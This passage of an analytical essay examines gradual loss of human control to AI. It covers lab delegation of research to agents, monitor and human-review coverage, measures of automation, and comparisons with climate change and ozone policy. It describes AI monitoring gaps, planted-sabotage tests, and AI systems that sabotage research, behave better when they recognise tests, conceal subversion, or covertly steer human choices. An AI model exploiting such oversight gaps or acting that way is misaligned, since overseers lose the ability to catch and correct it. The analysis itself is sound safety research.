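| AI-run businesses take resources that people need, and billions die | Yes, through deaths | Yes, if humanity dies out or never recovers |
| Society collapses and recovers after 20 years | Yes | No |
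| Society collapses and never recovers | Yes | Yes |

Kasirzadeh's collapse, Christiano's bang and Critch's production web would therefore count as devastation, but Christiano's whimper would not, at least while people were still getting richer.

Under Bostrom's wording, an event also counts if it is at least as bad as his benchmarks, so someone who thinks permanent powerlessness is worse than 1.2 billion deaths could include it. But the classification would then rest on a value judgment that many people would reject, especially if those who had lost control were healthy, comfortable and content.

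The existential version of the hypothesis fits better, because it covers any permanently ruined future, however few people die. It is normally the stricter version, since most disasters that ruin the whole future would kill a great many people first. Relative disempowerment is unusual because it might ruin the future without killing many people.

Whether losing human control would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on whose future counts. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources toward its own ends. Kasirzadeh also defines existential risk in terms of humanity. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. By his definition, people might lose control without an existential catastrophe if AI systems built a flourishing civilization of conscious beings. But the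 future would be blighted, however large the economy became, if they built what he has called a "Disneyland with no children", a society full of activity with no one conscious to enjoy it.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if it is permanent, meaning that people have no realistic way to restore their influence. This test is demanding, because societies have recovered from long periods of tyranny. But a fully automated tyranny could be harder to recover from because, unlike earlier ones, it would not need people to work, pay taxes or carry weapons.

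Finally, the hypothesis requires the outcome to be extremely likely if the world order doesn't change. Kulveit and colleagues claim only a "substantial" risk. They quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a further 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. This is one researcher's judgment, and even if it is right, 50 per cent is well short of the "almost certainly" that the hypothesis requires.

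## How much control has been handed to AI systems, and can the total be measured?

AI systems write most of the code at one top lab and lead about a quarter of its research work, while people there still make the biggest decisions. Nobody can yet combine such figures into a global total, because they measure different things and come from only a few companies.

### Use, execution, review and decisions

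Suppose a city council starts using AI to handle planning applications. When a planner asks the AI to explain a regulation, the council is using AI but not delegating to it. If the AI writes the report on an application, the council has delegated execution. If a second AI checks that report in place of a person, the council has also delegated review. If an AI grants or refuses permission, the council has delegated the decision.

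People can use AI heavily without losing control. A piano lets a composer write music that nobody could work out by singing, and the composer still chooses the notes. Similarly, a programmer who lets AI write every line of code may control more than before, provided she can say what the program should do, test it and reject it.

Conversely, an official who signs whatever the AI recommends has little control, even though every decision carries a human signature. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using only figures on how much people use AI, so they also need to watch people at work or interview them.

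### AI research inside the labs

The best-documented case is AI labs' delegation of their own research to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with limited supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, describes how this is happening. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for some of these companies, and they want governments to require more disclosure.

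Delegation to AI has gone furthest in execution. In November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Because that share is already close to 100 per cent, it can rise only slightly even if Anthropic hands over far more control.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a more informative figure, using a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and fit the parts together. At level 4, where AI "leads", agents do most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

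By August 2026, over 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or above. Claude led 26 per cent of it, up from under 1 per cent in February, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Claude also graded its own part in the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its part, both steps could have the same error.

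In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the rise to 26 per cent as a sign that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI. The definition of level 4 doesn't support that, because people still approve the results at that level. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that people keep control of the most consequential decisions.

They are more persuasive that an average can hide how unevenly AI's role is spread across projects. Suppose a lab has ten projects of ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If it leads two or three in every project, people are closely involved in all of them. If it leads every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere, those two projects could run with little human direction.

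OpenAI reports that its research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent time for every human workday in November, up from 3.1 in September. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. The ratio would also rise if agents took longer to do the same work or if researchers left.

The agents' abilities remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model).

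### How much of the agents' work do people check?

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside the labs. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of agent transcripts, the records of what agents did, so they work it out from other figures:

1. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. Anthropic says this is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week.
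3. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week. Dividing 50 by 100 million gives 0.00005 per cent, and dividing it by 50 million gives 0.0001 per cent.

People therefore review about one transcript in every one to two million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reports that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding transcripts went on to further review.

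The Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It also leaves out engineers who read an agent's code or redirect it while they work, so people may look at far more than these fractions suggest. A separate monitor checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000.

Human review of a tiny fraction of transcripts could still be enough if the monitors choose well. Suppose 100 of 100 million transcripts contain sabotage. Fifty transcripts picked at random would almost certainly include none. But if 40 of the 50 transcripts that the monitors send to reviewers contain sabotage, the reviewers could find all 40.

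The share of problems that both monitors and people miss would therefore be a more useful measure than the share of transcripts people read. Pistillo and colleagues suggest estimating it by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many go undetected. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies this way, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

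The speed of human response matters too. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If they cleared 50 urgent flags a week, 5,000 would take almost two years, though a company would presumably assign more people.

### Which decisions do people still make?

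OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees across the leading labs still make the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

AI systems are starting to make other decisions too. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person did little except set the direction. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

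The more steps of a project are handed to AI, the greater the pressure to hand over the rest. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person a day and that AI could do almost instantly. Automating one step shortens the project from ten days to nine, which makes it 11 per cent faster. Once eight steps are automated, automating a ninth shortens the project from two days to one, which doubles its speed. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, and The Decoder notes that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

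People may also approve decisions that an AI has in effect made for them. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, AI agents had secret instructions to favor a particular option, and the human participants chose it 86 per cent of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, the trial shows why counting the decisions people approve doesn't measure how many they really make. Pistillo and colleagues propose giving executives deliberately flawed proposals to see how many they reject.

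### Fourteen measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. It focuses mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap could narrow if agents make fewer mistakes than people, or widen if they produce work faster than anyone can understand it.

The table gives an important limitation of each measure.

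| Measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Real projects are longer, vaguer and messier |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results change with the tasks and the people's expertise |
| Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | Models that recognize a test and behave better |
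| Computing power needed for a given score | Why it fell, and how high scores could go |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Gains that staff misjudge or no longer notice |
| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Influence that staff play down, and poor decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | How carefully they think while reviewing |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Defects that nobody finds |
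| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts that AI conceals |
| Number and performance of researchers | Automation that makes the remaining human work more valuable |
| How a lab divides its computing power | Who decided how to divide it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Changes in wages or chip prices |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Approvals that people give without thinking |

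Headcount shows why these measures need careful interpretation. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and people are essential for the rest, a lab may hire more people, because each one now makes much more output possible. Staff numbers could keep rising until AI can do the last tenth, then fall suddenly.

Combining measures can help. Chan and colleagues say there may be serious cause for concern if defects and AI involvement in major decisions rise together, though neither increase is necessarily alarming on its own.

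The measures that most directly show how much control AI systems have are among those that companies have most reason to keep private. Chan and colleagues rate test scores and staff surveys as barely sensitive, but they rate data on AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report such data confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

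### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) approach the problem by asking which groups have the power to settle a matter. Their RAND paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

A group is a "decisive coalition" if it can determine the outcome when its members agree. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

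On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If an AI system takes one of five seats on a committee that decides by majority vote, people lose six of the ten three-person majorities they could have formed. With two AI seats, all three people have to agree to win without AI support. With three, the AI systems together can outvote the people, who can no longer decide anything alone. People's power therefore falls much faster at first than their share of the seats.

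Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. AI systems can gain decision-making power, as on this board. An organization can also reduce the number of people who decide, for example by cutting the board from five people to three. Every coalition would still be human, but two people could control the outcome instead of three. AI can also control the agenda. If it selects three proposals out of a hundred for the board to consider, five human members may vote freely without ever seeing the proposal they would have preferred.

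In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be an AI system running a whole government, but it could also be a human dictator. Anyone using the model to track AI would therefore have to look at who is in the coalition, as well as how many coalitions remain.

The main weakness of counting coalitions as a measure of control is that formal power can differ from real influence. Suppose five people sit on a board and each independently follows an AI adviser's choice between two options 86 per cent of the time. The majority would side with the adviser about 98 per cent of the time, even though all ten minimal coalitions contain only humans. The method works best where organizations have clear voting rules and voters reach their own conclusions.

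### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

Individuals can hand over judgment to AI too. Anthropic looked for this in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defined disempowerment as having less accurate beliefs, making value judgments one doesn't really hold, or acting against one's own values, as a result of talking to the AI.

For example, someone wondering whether to quit a job might form false beliefs about their chances elsewhere. They might start caring more about a job title than about the creative work they actually value. Or they might send an application Claude wrote that doesn't reflect what they want.

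The researchers couldn't follow people's lives, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations that remained after purely technical ones were filtered out, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. A "severe" rating meant the AI's role was so extensive that it fundamentally compromised the person's judgment.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
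|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Most conversations showed no meaningful potential for disempowerment, but at these rates, a million conversations would include about 770 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The problem was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and almost absent from those about software, where people delegate some of the largest tasks. The amount of work people delegate is therefore a poor measure of how much judgment they give up.

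People usually asked Claude to tell them who was in the wrong or to write a message for them, then accepted the answer with little argument. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or value judgments, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. User ratings therefore wouldn't reliably reveal the harm.

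Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, not from the main sample. Anthropic can't tell whether people began to rely on Claude more, whether different people were giving feedback, or whether better models left fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

The study covers one company's consumer product and doesn't weigh the harm against the good that other conversations did. It is better evidence that people sometimes surrender their judgment than that humanity is losing control. Someone who regrets a message to an ex-partner, for example, has been harmed but hasn't lost their vote or job.

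### Firms, governments and armed forces

Businesses appear to delegate more fully than individuals. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface was automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the AI. The figure for its chat service was about 50 per cent. The data cover early adopters of one company's models, and many of the tasks were coding or office work.

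Programmers also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, new users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which may be better or worse oversight. Most of the agent actions Anthropic studied on its public programming interface were low-risk and reversible.

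Figures like these may soon be out of date. Anthropic (2026) said in its June economic report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and it had to change its methods.

Governments and armed forces could lose the most important kinds of control, but none of these usage figures measures how many of their decisions AI makes. The published rules of the Utah prescription pilot suggest what a useful public record would contain. A similar record for welfare payments, visas or tax audits would show much more than the number of officials with access to a chatbot.

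Military delegation is harder to measure, partly because armed forces have good reasons for secrecy. Even an accurate count of autonomous drones wouldn't measure how much control they have been given, because a drone that flies itself to a place an officer has chosen takes over much less control than one that selects its own target. If an officer must approve each target but has only a few seconds to do it, the officer formally makes the decision but may in practice approve targets automatically.

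Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in military, democratic and critical infrastructure decisions. To enforce such a minimum, inspectors would need to know how much time and information people had, and whether decisions required their approval.

### Could one number cover everything?

These measures have no common unit, so lines of code, hours of agent time and board votes can't be added together the way tonnes of carbon dioxide from different emitters can. Even counting agents is difficult. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of the term, and OpenAI and Anthropic define it differently. If one agent starts ten helpers, one company might count one agent and another might count eleven.

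An index could combine the measures, but the result would depend on how much weight each received. Suppose firm A has delegated 90 per cent of its execution, 80 per cent of its review and none of its decisions, while firm B has delegated 30, 20 and 40 per cent. With equal weights, A scores 57 and B scores 30. If decisions count for 80 per cent and the other two for 10 per cent each, A scores 17 and B scores 37, so the data alone cannot show which firm has given up more control.

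A sum would also leave out interactions between delegated tasks. In the earlier example of clinics and pharmacies, handing over prescribing did harm only where AI also did the checking. Two economies with the same average level of delegation could therefore face very different dangers.

A separate total for each kind of decision is more realistic. Hospitals could report how many prescriptions reach patients without a doctor's review, and labs could report how many large training runs began without a person's independent judgment. Organizations could also count the important decisions they could hand back to people within a month. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking this ability, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise.

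Most of the data needed to measure how much control has been handed to AI systems are missing. Researchers would need a common list of important decisions, the error rates of human reviewers, and results from drills in which organizations work without AI. They would also need the same measures from many companies and governments over several years, in a form that outsiders could check.

Outside checks are still limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety dropped out of the assessment midway.

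The available figures show that delegation is growing quickly in a few places, but they don't measure how close any institution is to a point where people couldn't recover control.

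## How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

Climate change resembles delegation to AI more than it resembles AI racing. People and firms delegate tasks for much the same private reasons they burn fuel, whereas only a few labs decide how hard to race. But neither delegation nor racing has a measurable total like the carbon dioxide in the air. Even if AI matched actual climate change perfectly, that wouldn't make it a Type-2b vulnerability.

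| | Climate change | Racing | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of people who burn fuel, and a few hundred large producers | A few frontier labs | Potentially billions of users, and a few labs that supply most of them |
| Size of each contribution | Minute for a driver, up to 4 per cent of yearly emissions for a producer | Possibly large for a lab, small for a single cut | Minute for most tasks, unknown for major decisions |
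| Measurable total | Yes | No | Only for parts of it |
| Delay before harm | Decades, with some harm already visible | Perhaps months, perhaps no harm at all | Probably years |
| Attribution | Possible for large producers | Easier for a lab than for any one cut | Very hard |
| Reversibility | Slow and expensive | Quick for safeguards, impossible for published models | Good while people keep their skills |
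| Benefits to contributors | Energy, transport and profit | Revenue, investment and a lead over rivals | Savings of time and money |

### What one actor adds

The average concentration of carbon dioxide reached 426.8 parts per million in 2025, according to Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026). That is 53 per cent above the 1750 level. Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026) reports that the concentration grew by 0.8 parts per million a year in the 1960s and by 2.8 in the latest year.

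The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, or 2.6 °C if countries keep all their latest pledges (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026).

According to UNEP's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five more years of emissions at the current level would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. At that ratio, a car that emits 4 tonnes a year adds about two trillionths of a degree annually. Saudi Aramco, the largest fossil fuel producer, accounted for 1.65 billion tonnes in 2024, mostly through its customers. If its emissions stayed at that level, it would add about 0.0008 °C a year and take some 120 years to add 0.1 °C.

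Nobody can do this calculation for racing or delegation, which have no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Better measurement alone might not change much, though. Over the past decade, according to UNEP, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, even though everyone could see the total rising. An equally good measure of the danger from AI would help each lab check whether the others were holding back, but it wouldn't make holding back more profitable.

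### Actual warming and Bostrom's version

Bostrom uses an imaginary climate as his example because he doubts that the real one is dangerous enough to meet his threshold for devastation. He imagines 15 or 20 degrees of warming, more than five times the 2.8 °C that UNEP projects. Warming of 2.8 °C could do terrible harm without reaching that threshold, so a process could match actual climate change on every row of the table and still fall short.

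The outlook for the climate has also improved since Bostrom wrote. The forecasts he cited, of 3 to 4.5 °C, assumed no significant action and measured warming from 2000, when the planet had already warmed. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. This happened without a world government or much closer policing. The new national pledges would cut emissions by only 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, far short of the 45 per cent required by the most ambitious path still open. Still, this progress shows that a semi-anarchic world can sometimes reduce a Type-2b kind of problem without solving it.

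### Thirty-two companies

Billions of people may contribute to climate change, but they get their fossil fuels and cement from far fewer suppliers. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces more than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies. Saudi Aramco's share was the largest, at 4.28 per cent. The number of companies was 36 in 2023 and 38 five years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*.

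Bostrom still treats global warming as the model for Type-2b, because he counts the people who drive cars and fell trees. Someone could therefore argue that the small number of labs doesn't disqualify AI either.

The comparison with climate change works well for delegation. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions that InfluenceMap tracks come from customers burning the fuel that companies sell. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans resembles those customers, and the lab that supplies the system resembles an oil company.

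The argument works less well for racing, where the danger comes from what the labs do themselves. The closest equivalent in the oil industry is the emissions from producers' own operations, such as flaring gas and leaking methane, which are a much smaller share of the total. One lab's model might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas no oil company could ruin the climate alone, even in a century.

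AI development is also concentrated in far fewer countries than fossil fuel production. There are few frontier developers, and most are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the industry. In fossil fuels, states own 16 of the 20 largest emitters, and Inside Climate News reports that 17 of the 20 are controlled by countries that opposed a plan to phase out fossil fuels at the UN climate summit in November 2025.

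Labs also have more control over their product than oil companies do. An oil company can't make ordinary gasoline that releases no carbon dioxide, or take the gasoline back after a driver has burned it. A lab can change its model, forbid certain uses or withdraw it altogether, as long as customers reach it through the lab's own servers. For example, it could stop the model from rejecting a welfare claim unless an official had read the file. Customers who disliked the restriction could switch to another lab, so the restriction would probably have to apply to every lab. A lab loses most of this control over a model once it releases the weights.

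### Tracing the harm

Climate scientists can now connect particular companies with particular disasters. They know roughly how much each producer has emitted, so they can simulate the climate without that producer's emissions. Even a producer responsible for a few per cent of emissions can make a recognizable difference. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study by Quilcaille and colleagues, which found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest producers were enough to make possible more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

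After an AI catastrophe, investigators might find out fairly easily whose model was involved. They would find it harder to blame a particular cut in the lab's safety margin, because they would need to know what the model would have done if the safeguard had been in place.

The effects of delegation are even harder to trace to individual decisions. If citizens slowly lost their influence over a government, thousands of offices might each have handed some work to AI for reasons that seemed good at the time. No existing model of politics can reliably show what would have happened without one of those handovers.

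### Harm that stays hidden

Delegation to AI most resembles Bostrom's variant in which the harm from greenhouse gases stays hidden at first, then arrives abruptly. Actual warming has been more visible, with the past 11 years the warmest on record. But UNEP warns that further warming raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents.

Suppose a country lets AI read all its medical scans, which makes them cheaper and faster, and stops training radiologists. Each year 5 per cent of the remaining radiologists retire, and the country can cope with a failure of the AI as long as half of the original number are left. After 5 years, 77 per cent remain, and a failure would be a nuisance. After 14 years, 49 per cent remain, and a failure would leave many patients without a diagnosis.

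If training a radiologist takes eight years, the country has to restart training by year 5 for the first new radiologists to qualify in year 13. In year 5, it would have no bad experience to learn from. If it waited until a failure in year 14 exposed the problem, it would be short of radiologists until year 22.

This is very close to Bostrom's variant, and it would make a more cautious country's spending on radiologists look like waste for years.

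One important difference, however, is that carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, whereas skills are lost locally. If Denmark stops training radiologists, Brazil still has its own and could read some of Denmark's scans. Dependence on AI therefore builds up separately in each country, and the world would reach Bostrom's threshold only if many countries became dependent in essential sectors, such as food, water and power, and their systems failed together. Reliance on the same few models makes simultaneous failure more likely.

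The other difference is that in relative disempowerment the second phase, the sudden harm, might never come. Physics would guarantee the jump in temperature once the gases had built up, but the country without radiologists might be lucky enough to have an AI that never fails.

### Can people undo it?

Reversing climate change is slow. On the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about eight years of fossil fuel emissions at the present rate, and UNEP isn't sure it can be done.

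A lab can restore a safeguard within days, but it can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded or take back a discovery that its rivals have learned. Delegation is harder to reverse than a dropped safeguard but easier than a release or a discovery. The country in the example could recover by training radiologists for a decade or so, if somebody still knew how to teach them.

### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

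Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had fewer producers than fossil fuels do. A few chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of them for refrigerators and spray cans. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) notes that every country eventually ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, from these chemicals.

The treaty is working. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (王, 2026) quotes the agency's head, who expects a full recovery within decades.

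Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol much easier to accept. Chemical companies could sell the replacements, and someone who bought a new refrigerator hardly noticed the change. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Violations could be detected in the air. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used air samples to show that someone was releasing the banned chemical. Other scientists traced much of the release to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

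The small number of producers makes this an encouraging precedent for racing, but whether a substitute exists depends on how much money or time safety takes. Adopting a safeguard that costs a lab 1 per cent of its revenue is like switching to a different coolant, whereas a lab competing to be first has no substitute if the safeguard delays it by six months. A rule that delayed every lab equally would at least leave their order unchanged. Inspectors would have to enforce it without air samples, because a secret training run leaves no chemical trace.

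A substitute for delegation would have to save people time while leaving them able to take over. A hospital might let AI read most scans but have its radiologists read every tenth one unaided. That would cost more than full automation, though much less than giving up AI.

Substitutes can cause new problems. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs without harming the ozone layer, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide, and in 2016 countries had to agree to phase them down too. Labs may be repeating this pattern when they use AI monitors to check agents that work too fast for people to follow. The monitors make the agents safer, but using them also delegates more of the reviewing to AI.

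Exemptions matter too. The Montreal Protocol allows factories to use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, on the assumption that little will escape. Down To Earth reports that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. An AI rule that covered only released models would rest on a similar assumption about unreleased ones.

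### What others have made of the comparison

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said countries had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and must not repeat that delay with AI. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also warns that climate change took decades to confront and that decades could be too long for AI.

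The point about time is strongest for racing. Delaying climate action by five years adds about a tenth of a degree of warming, which is harmful but leaves most future warming avoidable. Gan's whole takeoff lasts 18 months, so if such a takeoff is coming, a response delayed by five years could come after it has ended. Delegation probably allows more time, but as the radiologist example shows, the time to act may be long before anything goes wrong.

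Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also thinks AI is the harder problem in one respect. He told Reuters in May 2023 that the remedy for climate change is easy to state, because people just have to stop burning carbon, whereas it isn't clear what they should do about AI. His point is weaker for racing than it was, since many people in the industry now support some form of slowing down, which is as easy to state as "stop burning carbon" and perhaps as hard to agree on. He still seems right about delegation, because hardly anyone wants to stop using AI altogether and nobody knows which tasks people have to keep.

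The most serious objection to the comparison is that estimates of AI risk have weaker evidence behind them than climate projections. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that estimates of extinction from AI are based on neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory. Climate projections are based on well-tested physics. Gan's 75 per cent therefore deserves much less confidence than UNEP's 2.8 °C, and presenting them as the same kind of number would be misleading.

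This doesn't mean governments should wait for better numbers. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. But they had a chemical theory that was already 13 years old and supported by laboratory experiments. Nobody yet has as good a theory of how racing or delegation would lead to catastrophe.

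## Who is responsible for a harm to which many contributed?

People who knowingly contribute to a harm can share responsibility for it, even if none of them could have prevented it alone. This principle is fairly easy to apply to a handful of AI labs, whose leaders know the danger and make the decisions. It is harder to apply to thousands of firms that each delegate a little work to AI, because most of them couldn't foresee the result. It makes more sense to give those firms a duty to help fix the problem than to blame them.

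### Many hands

In modern government, so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson would ask separately whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted willingly and with enough knowledge. He rejects the two usual answers because blaming whoever is at the top may punish a minister who knew nothing, while blaming the whole department treats the official who objected like the one who lied.

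The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply her four barriers to accountability to machine learning:

1. Many people build a system, so each can point to the others.
2. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable.
3. People blame the computer as if it had made a moral choice.
4. Companies own software without accepting liability for it.

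A bank whose AI system wrongly rejects a loan could use all four excuses. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that the responsibility gap often comes from the number of people involved, from engineers to procurement officers, rather than from doubt about whether a machine can be a moral agent.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues use climate change as a case to look for a morally troubling gap in responsibility, in which a group as a whole seems responsible but none of its members do. Whether the gap matters depends on why people want to assign responsibility. It may be no great injustice if no motorist deserves punishment for global warming, but it is a serious problem if no one has a duty to cut emissions.

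### Blame and duty

Someone can be causally, morally or legally responsible for a harm without being responsible in all three ways. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused the injury but may deserve no blame. An employer may legally have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong.

Responsibility can also concern the future instead of the past. Philosophers use the term "remedial responsibility" when some people have more of a duty than others to put a bad situation right. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* applies the idea to drug residues in rivers, which drug makers, doctors, patients and wastewater plants could all help to reduce. The usual reasons for giving someone the duty are that they were at fault, helped cause the harm, have ties to the people affected or are able to help. A wastewater plant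 might be the most able to help even though it had no part in making, prescribing or using the drugs.

### Five labs and 10,000 firms

Suppose five labs each skip one week of testing before a release. One of the models then causes a catastrophe that the skipped week would have prevented.

Suppose 10,000 firms each remove one human review of what their AI systems do. A fault in a widely used model then goes unnoticed for months and causes $10 billion of damage. Reviewers would have caught it in time if at least 2,000 of the firms had kept their reviews.

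The damage would still have happened if any one of the 10,000 firms had kept its reviewer. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers give up on individual responsibility too quickly in such cases. They use a broader test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Any 8,001 removals were just enough to let the fault through, so each removal was a necessary part of some such set. By this test, every firm helped cause the damage, and each could have avoided doing so by keeping its reviewer.

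Responsibility also depends on what the firms knew. A manager who dropped a review after a year without errors could not have known that the model had a hidden fault, or that thousands of other managers were doing the same. That ignorance is a good excuse until a regulator or the supplier warns the manager.

Lab leaders know more about the danger, so ignorance is a poor excuse for them. The lab whose model failed caused the catastrophe. The other four took the same risk and were lucky, like drunk drivers who get home safely. Those four labs deserve blame for recklessness, but not for the catastrophe unless their haste led the failed model's lab to hurry.

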